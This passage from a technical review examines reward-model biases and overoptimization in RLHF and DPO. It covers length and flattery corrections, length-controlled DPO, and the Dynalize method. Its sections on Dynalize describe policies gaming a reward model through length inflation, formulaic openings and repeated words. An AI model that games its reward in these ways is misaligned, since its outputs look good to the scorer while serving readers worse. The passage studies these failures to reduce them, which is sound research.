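Fein and colleagues nevertheless group length, uncertainty and position together as *low-complexity* biases, which a linear correction can reduce. Removing the directions for all three lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. They do not consider this a meaningful loss because it falls within a five-point margin, but that margin is generous, since only about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

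### Biases that resist a linear correction

The same method did not work for flattery. Fein and colleagues added a user's guess to each question and measured how often the reward model gave its highest score to an answer that agreed with the guess. They distinguish *regressive* agreement, where a wrong guess changes the model's top choice from a correct answer to the guessed one, from *progressive* agreement, where a correct guess changes it from a wrong answer to the correct one. A good correction would reduce regressive agreement without reducing progressive agreement. The table gives simple averages of their results on four benchmarks.

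| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong guess, before and after removal | Agrees with a correct guess, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 67.3%, 64.4% | 43.5%, 29.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 45.6%, 34.8% | 47.3%, 25.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 25.8%, 18.3% | 43.6%, 25.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 51.9%, 50.1% | 81.8%, 28.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 29.3%, 24.5% | 39.2%, 26.5% |

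On average across the five models, harmful agreement fell by about 6 points and helpful agreement by about 24. On school mathematics, however, the Allen Institute's model agreed with wrong guesses 88.7 per cent of the time after the correction, up from 75.6 per cent.

The removed direction separates agreement from disagreement, so removing it affects both harmful and helpful agreement. Reducing only the harmful kind would require a direction that separates the two. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the activations. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, was between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC for separating long answers from short ones was at least 0.99 in all four newer models.

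They also describe a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. They measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a response, relative to the median of the others, and correlated this with reward across 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, or roughly 1 per cent of the variance in reward ranks, but the largest was 0.37.

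It is less clear that these correlations reflect a bias. All five reward models had their highest correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even though two are built on Llama and one on DeBERTa. Responses to which Qwen assigns high probability may simply be better.

The evidence that style resists a linear correction is also weaker than the evidence that flattery does. In the classifier test, removing one direction lowered the AUC from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62 for style and from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54 for position. The results for style and position overlap considerably, although Fein and colleagues put them in different classes.

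Other recent methods intervene on finer units than a single direction. SteerRM (2026) targets format bias with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features. Other work intervenes on individual neurons.

### Why pooled correlation is the wrong target

The four newer reward models penalised verbose answers to mathematics problems, but across all the responses in RewardBench 2, their scores had positive rank correlations with length, from 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations combine responses to different prompts and, as with ODIN, may differ from the correlations within each prompt. Some kinds of prompt may get both longer answers and higher scores.

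In an invented example, a reward model scores two answers to a factual question and two answers to a request for an essay. Within each prompt, length doesn't affect the scores. Calibration fits a straight line to all four scores by length and subtracts it. The line rises by 0.8 points per 50 tokens.

| Prompt | Tokens | Original score | Score expected at this length | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
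| Factual question | 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Factual question | 100 | 1.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Essay request | 150 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Essay request | 200 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

The pooled correlation falls from 0.89 to exactly zero. But the shorter answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one, so the within-prompt correlation is −1. Calibration has created a bias towards short answers in a reward model that had no length bias.

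The reason is that pooled covariance has two parts. If every prompt has the same number of responses,

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between prompt averages.

After calibration, the second part is +10 in the example and the first is −10. The sum is zero, although neither part is.

Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so adding any amount b(x) to the score of every response to prompt x leaves the winner unchanged. The optimal policy in KL-penalised reinforcement learning doesn't change either, because adding b(x) multiplies e^(r/τ) by the same factor for every response to x, and normalising the probabilities cancels that factor. GRPO removes b(x) before the policy update, since it scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. A developer could therefore set the pooled correlation to almost any value by changing b(x), without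 affecting which responses training makes more likely.

### Comparing the two corrections

Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections with best-of-N, using 64 responses from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each prompt. They fitted each correction on one set of prompts and evaluated it on another, which contained 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval or 807 problems from GSM8K. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. The within-prompt correlations were very different:

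| Reward model | AlpacaEval: original | AlpacaEval: calibrated | AlpacaEval: direction removed | GSM8K: original | GSM8K: calibrated | GSM8K: direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
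| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |

Calibration left all four newer models with negative correlations on AlpacaEval and positive ones on GSM8K. The correlations grew in magnitude for three of the models on AlpacaEval and for all four on GSM8K. One would expect these opposite signs if calibration were subtracting differences between prompts. On AlpacaEval, the fitted curve must have risen with length, so subtracting it penalised long answers. On GSM8K, the curve must have fallen for these four models, probably because harder problems get longer solutions and more wrong answers, so subtracting it gave long answers extra credit.

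Calibration did work for the DeBERTa model, which strongly favoured longer answers to the same prompt. Strong length bias may also explain why Huang and colleagues obtained better policies, since they trained them with two reward models from a group selected for severe length bias. Newer reward models have little of this bias left, so most of what calibration removes from their scores may be differences between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the curve should avoid the problem. Lamparth and colleagues define such a centred correction in their theory, but they did not include centred calibration in this comparison.

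The comparison also favours projection in some ways. Three of the five authors helped develop projection, and Fein and colleagues report the same experiment in their own paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence. For AlpacaEval, they estimated the length direction from the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt, which cancels differences between prompts, whereas calibration used the pooled data. They also ran calibration only at its standard strength, although Huang and colleagues allow users to adjust it.

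The effects on the chosen responses were mostly small. On GSM8K, calibration reduced the accuracy of responses chosen with the Allen Institute's model from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. Average accuracy over the five reward models was 62.1 per cent originally, 61.2 with calibration and 62.8 with projection. Projection's gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent; the other four changed by at most 0.2 points.

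On AlpacaEval, Lamparth and colleagues compared the responses chosen after each correction with those the uncorrected reward model chose. The length-controlled win rate was 51.5 to 54.4 per cent with projection for four of the five reward models, and 48.2 to 51.2 per cent with calibration across all five.

The Allen Institute's model was the exception for projection. Its within-prompt correlation rose from −0.061 to almost zero, but its new choices won only 46.2 per cent of comparisons, compared with 48.7 per cent after calibration. Removing the length effect within prompts therefore does not ensure better choices. The correction may have removed useful information along with length, or shifted the choices towards some other feature, such as a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure other features here, but they prove that scores on a fixed set of test responses cannot distinguish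 these outcomes.

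## Controlling length while the policy is trained

Calibration and projection correct an existing reward model, so they don't apply to direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward, as Singhal and colleagues did, but in DPO the penalty must go into the training loss. This adds only one term, so researchers can train the same policy with and without the penalty and compare how the two versions overoptimize.

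### DPO and its implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual KL-penalised objective, whose best policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting model π₀ by e^(r/τ) and divides by a normalising term Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + τ log Z(x).

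Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, and the first term recovers that reward from how much training has changed the probability of each response. This term is the *implicit reward*, r̂. Z(x) is expensive to estimate, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss because both responses have the same prompt. With y₁ as the preferred response, the loss becomes

DPO loss = −log σ(m), where m = r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂).

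Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(−m). The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and approaches zero when the preferred response has a much higher implicit reward than the rejected one. The policy does not generate responses during training.

### Where the length term enters

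Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract α|y| from the reward in the original objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α sets the strength of the penalty. The same derivation then gives a loss with one more term:

length-controlled loss = −log σ(m + α(|y₁| − |y₂|)).

The extra term discourages length, even though its plus sign makes it look like a bonus. If the preferred response is longer, the term accounts for part of the rater's choice, so the implicit reward has less to account for. The gradient weight becomes σ(−m − α(|y₁| − |y₂|)), so pairs that the longer response won count less and pairs that the shorter one won count more.

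For a pair of responses with 120 and 80 tokens and α = 0.01, the length term is 0.4 if the longer response won and −0.4 if the shorter one did. At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so m is zero and plain DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.50. The length term lowers this weight to 0.40 if the longer response won and raises it to 0.60 if the shorter one did.

Now suppose the data contain many such pairs, the responses in each pair differ only in length, and the longer one wins 60 per cent of the time. Plain DPO settles where σ(m) = 0.6, which means m = 0.405. With τ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the long response against the short one by e^4.05, or about 58, so a mild preference among raters becomes a very strong one in the policy. With the length term, m settles at about 0.005 and the odds rise by only 6 per cent.

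The cancellation is this close only because 0.01 suits a gap of 40 tokens. If raters also chose the longer response 60 per cent of the time when the gap was 400 tokens, the length term would be 4 and m would settle at −3.6, so the policy would strongly avoid the longer response. A linear penalty assumes that raters' preference for length grows in proportion to the gap. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) reports that FiMi-RM, which fits a curve instead, improves the length-controlled win rate when used with DPO.

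### Results on length and win rate

Park and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model, on Anthropic's HH, a set of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 on HH and 37.9 against 35.2 on TL;DR. Plain DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers were only slightly longer than the starting model's.

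GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same τ, length control slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. This is a good result because the length-controlled answers were much shorter and GPT-4 prefers long ones. Park and colleagues also compared length-controlled runs at a small τ with plain runs at τ = 0.5, which gave answers of similar length. The controlled runs had win rates close to 20 per cent higher on HH and 15 per cent higher on TL;DR. But they had moved further from the starting model, so some of the advantage may come from more optimization.

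Another experiment compared plain DPO with a length-controlled run over two passes through the HH data. Plain DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of the first pass, when its answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. After that, only length and KL divergence kept growing. The length-controlled run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, less than 40 per cent of its KL divergence, and answers little more than half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO had exploited the judge's preference for length and then failed to learn subtler features.

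They also measured how closely the implicit reward followed length. It had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on answers the policies wrote, even for length-controlled policies. Lamparth and colleagues cite this pattern as evidence that length bias is a structural weakness of DPO-like methods.

The pattern could partly be an artefact of the measure. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens of log [π/π₀], and when the policy writes the text, the expected value of each term is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to accumulate more implicit reward, even if the policy has no preference for length. This doesn't necessarily hold for answers from the dataset. The variance figures are thus weaker evidence of length bias than the growth in answer length. *Length Desensitization in Direct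 Preference Optimization* (2024) also argues that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and reports that its modified version of DPO shortened outputs by 10 to 40 per cent while improving performance.

### Whether the win rate still falls

The HH runs suggest that length control might prevent overoptimization, but they cover only one value of τ, and the controlled run stayed much closer to its starting model. A proper test requires a range of KL divergences. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues ran such a test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which shares three authors with the paper by Park and colleagues.

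They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 TL;DR comparisons, using seven values of τ for each size and three losses, DPO and the related IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 prompts. Without length control, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline with IPO. The reinforcement learning curve from Gao and colleagues fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of KL divergence fit about as well.

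Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested length control only on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win rate still rose and then fell, and they graph the decline without stating its size. The length-controlled policy did better once they corrected the win rate for length, but it did worse than plain DPO at low KL divergence.

The paper's suggestion that length control may worsen overoptimization is doubtful because the judge probably favours longer answers. Park and colleagues found that plain DPO's answers get longer as τ falls, so the judge's bias may have hidden some of the plain policy's decline. The length-controlled policy would have gained less from this bias, so it could score lower even if its answers were no worse.

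The bias doesn't explain why the controlled policy declined at all, unless the penalty made its summaries too short at high KL divergence. That is possible because a small τ magnifies any error in α. If the penalty overcorrects by 0.1 points between two summaries, it changes their relative odds by a factor of 1.2 at τ = 0.5 but 7.4 at τ = 0.05. But the controlled summaries Park and colleagues examined were still slightly longer than the starting model's, which makes this explanation less likely.

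Some overoptimization probably remained after length control, in one model on one dataset. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about three points, which is too large to estimate precisely how much remained. The test also provides little evidence about other model sizes. In a separate regression, length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, so length control might matter most for that model.

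### Whether DPO fails for the same reason

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues take the remaining decline as evidence that policies can exploit features other than length. They also give an explanation that doesn't require any such feature. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability. One rater prefers A to B and another prefers B to A. DPO's loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy keeps A and B equally likely. The policy can do this by giving each a probability of one half, or by giving both the same tiny probability and nearly always writing C, which no rater has seen.

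Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found similar behaviour in a small artificial task with a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences that were absent from the data. In reinforcement learning, once the policy began generating those sequences, a reward model would have scored them and the KL penalty would have applied. DPO has neither check, so its policy can get worse without exploiting a feature that raters or the implicit reward overvalue.

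*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) traces the problem to how DPO limits distance from the starting model. Near the start of training, the loss acts much like a KL penalty. But it only uses responses in the dataset, and as the policy moves away from the starting model, these become less representative of what the policy writes. In an example with four possible responses, the gradient of this built-in penalty could point away from the gradient of the true KL divergence when τ was small.

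Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the ratio of the current policy's probability of writing those two responses to the starting model's, and they cap extreme values. They report that this reduces overoptimization, especially when τ is small. The correction has no length term, although keeping a policy closer to its starting model may also keep its answers shorter.

If poor control of distance from the reference policy causes much of DPO's decline, the remaining overoptimization is only weak evidence that other shortcuts exist. It also may not predict how policies behave when trained against an explicit reward model, since Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues say the causes may differ between the two settings.

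### Separating requested length from preferred length

Park's penalty applies to every prompt, including one that asks for a long answer. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to recognise whether a response is the length the prompt requests. They first tested ordinary reward models on OpenAssistant pairs with the prompt removed or replaced. The models chose the same response as before in more than 85 per cent of cases, and their accuracy hardly changed. Cai and colleagues attribute this to length, though a preference for clear writing would also persist when the prompt changed.

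The simplest approach is to add length instructions to the prompts and train on the usual pairs of responses. Reward models trained this way learned to follow the instructions but became worse at judging content. *Response-conditioned* training instead keeps the response fixed and compares two prompts:

- A preferred response should score higher under its original prompt than under the same prompt with a length instruction that it violates.
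- A rejected response should score higher under a prompt with a length instruction that it satisfies than under its original prompt.

For example, a preferred 120-word answer to "Why is the sky blue?" should score lower if the prompt adds "in 50 words or less". Since the response is the same, any fixed bonus for its length cancels out, and the reward model can only learn from the comparison by relating length to the instruction. Training on just one kind of comparison fails because the model learns to lower the score, or to raise it, whenever the prompt contains a length instruction.

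Because of the same cancellation, these comparisons don't directly penalise a bonus for length, and the original preference pairs, which may encourage one, remain in the training data. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning about length explicitly makes the model less likely to use it as an implicit sign of quality. Their results are consistent with this but don't test the mechanism. On pairs that GPT-4o had rewritten so that length no longer predicted the label, ordinary reward models were 54 to 61 per cent accurate, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for ODIN and 70 to 73 per cent for response-conditioned models.

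The method also works with DPO. The table shows the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which a judge model preferred each trained policy's answer to its starting model's, with average response length in brackets.

| Starting model | Plain DPO | DPO with Park's length term | Response-conditioned DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 33.5% (517) | 40.4% (583) | 45.4% (208) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruct | 28.4% (261) | 34.2% (235) | 44.6% (228) |
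| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 46.3% (436) | 49.1% (466) | 58.1% (202) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 42.5% (248) | 42.6% (216) | 64.3% (205) |

Response-conditioned DPO won more often and gave shorter answers in all four cases. Park's method produced longer answers than plain DPO on both base models, so its recommended settings may not have suited these models and data. Response-conditioned training roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and this extra training may explain some of its advantage. Cai and colleagues report one result per policy rather than results across a range of KL divergences, so overoptimization could still occur later in training.

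### Tests on newer models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated the comparison with and without length control across KL divergences on a newer model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in Gemma 2 2B on HH, but did not include a length-controlled version. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes such curves as common among methods of this kind.

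Newer papers that include Park's method usually compare finished policies. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports win rates against an older GPT-4 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult requests. When training began from a model that had only been trained to imitate example answers, the length term reduced the win rate from 38.5 to 28.7 per cent and average length from 921 to 731 tokens. When it began from a finished assistant, the win rate was 54.0 per cent without the term and 55.0 with it, and length barely changed. How much the length term lowers the win rate therefore seems to depend heavily on the starting model, although the drop in the first case may partly reflect the judge's preference for longer answers.

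*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) estimates the correction during training instead of fixing it beforehand. It adds a bias parameter to DPO's loss whenever only one of the two responses has a chosen attribute, such as being at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Each rater can have a separate parameter. On MultiPref, which contains 30,847 judgements from 227 raters, BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening that plain DPO caused in models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. KL divergence was no higher than with plain DPO, and judged quality did not fall. In a separate test with two planted biases, correcting for only one of them removed only part of it and left the other in the policy.

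Ferrara and colleagues also prove that preference votes can't show how much of the raters' shared preference for length is bias, although they can show that one rater favours length more than another. If every rater's bias parameter rises by some amount and the policy's own reward for length falls by the same amount, the predicted votes don't change. By default, BA-DPO keeps the attribute about as common as it is in the starting model, which treats the shared preference as bias. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative choice. Park's α has the same problem, because the implicit reward can offset any value of α and predict the votes equally well. More preference data of the same kind therefore can't determine how strong the length penalty should be.

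## Penalising each exploit as it appears: Dynalize

Nearly all the corrections described so far target a feature chosen before the policy starts training, usually length, so they don't respond if the policy finds another way to raise its score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, which identifies its targets during training. Dynalize keeps an ordinary reward model but uses a language model to look for exploits in the policy's current outputs, then deducts from the reward for each exploit it finds. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DR Tulu (2025) had already written negative rules against exploits as they emerged. DR Tulu added these rules to a reward based on written criteria, whereas Dynalize adds its penalties to a learned preference model.

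### From exploit to penalty

Every five training steps, a language model called GLM 5.2 reads 32 *rollouts* (responses the policy has sampled during training), grouped by prompt and shown with their proxy rewards. Baldo and colleagues instruct it to report only flaws that the higher-scored responses have and the lower-scored ones lack, and that clearly make a response worse for its reader. They also tell it that it may return an empty list, and that this is better than penalising genuine quality. A second prompt filters out any candidate that overlaps with an existing penalty. This process runs alongside training without holding it up.

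A judge model then checks every rollout against all active penalties. With r as the proxy reward, the policy trains on

reward = r(x, y) − λ · Σ_k v_k(x, y),

where v_k is 1 if the judge finds flaw k in the response and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the cost of one flaw. Dynalize drops penalties that have fallen out of use, but it can bring them back. In creative writing, it introduced a penalty called "Excessive length inflation" at step 25, for stories running well over 2,000 words, and reintroduced it at step 45 for stories over 2,500.

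Dynalize can miss uncommon exploits because it looks for them in samples of 32 rollouts. If rollouts were independent, a behaviour that occurs in 2 per cent of responses would be missing from about half of these samples. The judge is also given only one response and its conversation, so each penalty must describe something wrong within a single response. Dynalize therefore can't catch a problem that only appears across responses, such as every reply opening with the same harmless word.

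### Results on counselling and creative writing

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. In clinical counselling, the policy writes the next reply in a real conversation from a private dataset. The reward model for this task was trained on about 30,000 samples. In creative writing, the policy writes a short story for a prompt from a Reddit forum.

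Two external benchmarks served as the gold reward. The counselling benchmark was *MindEval*, which Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) designed with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient, using one of 50 profiles, and another rates the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The story benchmark was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, in which a judge model scores 96 stories on 22 criteria and the average is rescaled to 0–100.

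| Benchmark | Reward model alone, peak and final | Dynalize, peak and final |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval | 3.69, 3.37 | 3.92, 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench Creative Writing | 58.9, 54.8 | 62.1, 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the policy overoptimized on both tasks. With Dynalize, its scores on both peaked higher and fell less afterwards. For a rough sense of scale, 12 models scored between 2.16 and 3.83 on MindEval in tests by Pombal and colleagues, although those tests used longer conversations and a different patient simulator and judge.

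The counselling result depends on how reliable MindEval is. In its validation, the judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the average of four psychologists on which of two systems had handled a patient better in 67 per cent of comparisons. Individual psychologists agreed with the average of their colleagues in 59 to 68 per cent, so the judge was about as reliable as one psychologist. Baldo and colleagues, however, used a different judge, GLM 5.2, which also played the patients and wrote Dynalize's penalties, so its ratings may reflect the same preferences as the penalties. They had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rate the same conversations, and both also placed Dynalize well ahead at the end of training.

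MindEval and the penalties also overlap in what they measure. One of MindEval's five criteria covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated or formulaic phrasing, and Baldo and colleagues used a version of the judge's prompt with guidelines on length. Dynalize led on every criterion, but its lead was by far the largest on naturalness, where training on the reward model alone also did the most damage. The judge may therefore exaggerate the decline in quality from that training, whereas judges that favoured long answers in earlier experiments could hide a decline.

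### What the reward model favoured

Without penalties, the policy began to repeat a few patterns. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose to about 60 per cent, and eventually nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The repetition also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer, even though the reward model doesn't score that reasoning. In creative writing, the share of reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

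In one published example, a counsellor asks whether a patient managed to pause before reacting to a growing irritation, and the patient replies "Kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone answered in roughly 200 words. It opened with "Okay", recapped the patient's week, and gave a bulleted list of three exercises. The Dynalize policy asked, in 32 words, what that had looked like in the moment.

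Dynalize reduced these habits without removing all of them. It penalises offering the patient a choice between options, yet in another example the policy's reply included a question about whether an ice cream outing had been "a special place, or just a spontaneous thing". It penalises em-dashes only when they separate nearly every clause, and three of the four published replies from the Dynalize policy contain an em-dash.

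Dynalize penalised length in creative writing even though the reward model's data had already been balanced to prevent a preference for length. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) built the dataset from pairs of Reddit stories and treated the one with more upvotes as preferred. The preferred story was longer in 65 per cent of pairs before *LitBench* balanced the data, much as Singhal and colleagues had done. It also excluded stories of more than 2,048 tokens. The policy's stories eventually ran past 2,500 words, so the reward model was scoring texts longer than any it had learned from. Balancing can't prevent this extremal Goodhart failure, because it only removes a preference for length within the range of the data.

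*LitBench* also gives reason to doubt how well such a reward model ranks machine-written stories. Its best model matched the upvotes on 78 per cent of held-out pairs of human stories. But when the model ranked 64 machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts, crowd workers preferred the top-ranked story to the bottom-ranked one in only 57 per cent of comparisons.

### Surface features and faults of content

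Dynalize accepted 20 different penalties in counselling and 15 in creative writing. Some concern how a response is worded, laid out or stretched, while others concern what it tells the patient or what happens in the story. Sorted this way, the lists divide roughly as follows:

| Task | Surface features | Faults of content |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 9, such as filler before a question, stacked questions, hedged phrasing and em-dashes | 11, such as crediting the patient with an insight they haven't expressed, or turning to future plans when they are describing the present |
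| Creative writing | 6, such as excessive length, repeating a line from the prompt and inserting blocks of fake documents | 9, such as a villain who changes sides after one short speech, or a twist that excuses the hero's guilt |

The division is a matter of judgement. Five of the counselling penalties listed under content target explanations that the patient didn't ask for, such as how an exercise affects the nervous system. These explanations are penalised partly for their length, and counting the five penalties as surface features would change the split to 14 and 6. Of the 20 counselling descriptions, 12 mention length explicitly. The five penalties also overlap heavily, despite the check for duplicates, so the policy could be penalised several times for one unwanted paragraph.

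The language model had help finding some of these patterns, because its instructions mention length inflation, stacked questions, formulaic openings and closings, and templated structure as typical examples. The instructions helped less with the faults of plot and characterisation, and it is hard to see how a developer could have listed those in advance. The penalty introduced at step 40, for escalating stakes to a cosmic scale, probably identifies the reason for the word "galactic" better than a ban on the word would.

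Several penalties target faults that clinicians also recognise. Psychologists who read other models' conversations for MindEval criticised one reply for offering four options to a severely depressed patient, and complained of too much text in a single turn. These faults aren't spurious features as defined earlier, because removing them makes the response better. The reward model either hadn't learned to penalise them or had learned to reward something that came with them.

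### How much of the decline remains

The benchmark scores allow a rough estimate of residual overoptimization. On MindEval, the decline from peak to final score was 0.32 points with the reward model alone and 0.12 with Dynalize. On EQ-Bench, it was 4.1 and 1.6 points. Somewhat under two fifths of the decline therefore remained in both tasks. The two other judges give lower figures for counselling:

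| Task and judge | Decline, reward model alone | Decline with Dynalize | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, GLM 5.2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 38% |
| Counselling, Kimi-K3 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 23% |
| Counselling, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.54 | 0.07 | 13% |
| Creative writing, GLM 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 39% |

All three counselling rows cover the same conversations, so changing the judge alone moves the share from 38 to 13 per cent. The close agreement between the two tasks under GLM 5.2 is probably a coincidence.

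Even with a perfect judge, these shares wouldn't measure how much exploitation was left. Each peak is the highest of many noisy scores, so a policy can show a decline when its true quality never fell. If quality stayed constant across 20 checkpoints and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, the best score would be about 0.09 points above the final one on average. This error size is hypothetical, but it would account for most of the 0.12-point decline in GLM 5.2's scores and all of the 0.07-point decline in the other judges' scores. Repeated runs would help separate noise from a real decline, but the counselling figures come from a single run of each method.

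Proxy reward also rose less with Dynalize, so its policy was optimized less. A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop would also have reduced the decline, without making the reward harder to exploit. But less optimization can't be the whole explanation, because Dynalize's final score was higher than the best score the policy reached at any point when trained on the reward model alone, on both benchmarks and under all three judges.

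The content of the penalties is another reason not to treat the share of the decline that Dynalize prevented as the share that named shortcuts caused. Subtracting a length penalty removes credit for one named shortcut, but a penalty for a villain's unbelievable change of heart adds information about what makes a story good. By the count above, more than half of Dynalize's penalties are of this second kind. Dynalize therefore works partly as a second reward model that penalises flaws that the first one misses, and some of its advantage would probably appear even if the first had no spurious preferences.

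The list of penalties had not settled by the end. Nine of the 20 counselling penalties first appeared after step 100, the last at step 187. Some of these late penalties reword earlier ones, including three of the five against unrequested explanations, so the discovery of new exploits had probably slowed more than the raw count shows.

### Whole conversations and a retrained reward model

Baldo and colleagues then tested, in counselling only, two changes that might make the reward model harder to exploit in the first place. The first was to train on whole conversations. In the main experiment, the policy wrote one reply to a conversation taken from the dataset, so the reward model's input never included the policy's earlier replies. Including them might have lowered the score when every reply began with "Okay". In the new setting, a simulated patient answered each reply, and the policy wrote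 up to four replies per conversation. The reward was the average score of those replies, minus one deduction for each distinct penalty that any reply triggered.

The ordinary reward model was still exploitable. MindEval scores rose and then fell as proxy reward kept climbing, whereas they stayed high with Dynalize. (Baldo and colleagues plot these results but don't give the scores as numbers.) Dynalize accepted 13 penalties by step 195. Some matched penalties from the earlier run, including those against stacked questions and choices between options. Others suit longer exchanges, such as one against ending with a stock question about whether the patient has anything else to discuss.

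For the second test, they used what Dynalize had found to correct the reward model itself. They paired training rollouts that responded to the same prompt. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalty and had a proxy reward above the 75th percentile, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 samples and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61 per cent, compared with 78.48 for the original.

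A policy trained against the new reward model overoptimized in the same way, with its MindEval score rising and then falling as proxy reward grew. When Baldo and colleagues ran Dynalize with this reward model, it accepted 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from those in the first list. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases, so the search for exploits has to continue during training.

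The penalties only partly support this, because at least six of the 15 closely match earlier ones. Two of the six concern restating the patient's words before a question, two asking several questions at once, one offering a choice of answers, and one explaining the clinical rationale. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists. The retraining seems to have left some of the targeted biases in place, so new exploits may not be the only cause of the renewed decline. The accuracy figures don't resolve this, because a test set of ordinary pairs may contain few examples of these behaviours. Baldo and colleagues' choice of preferred responses may also have preserved other biases, because each response had to score well with the original reward model. The new model therefore learned from examples that reflected any preference Dynalize hadn't yet identified.

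Some of the exploits look new. One penalty targets praise for the patient's remarks as "really useful" or "really honest". Another targets replies of a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", that show no warmth and don't acknowledge what the patient has said. Many of the added pairs had trained the reward model to prefer replies without padding, so these short replies may result from overcorrection, or from bias substitution, with a preference for brevity replacing one for length.

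## What share of reward exploitation named features explain

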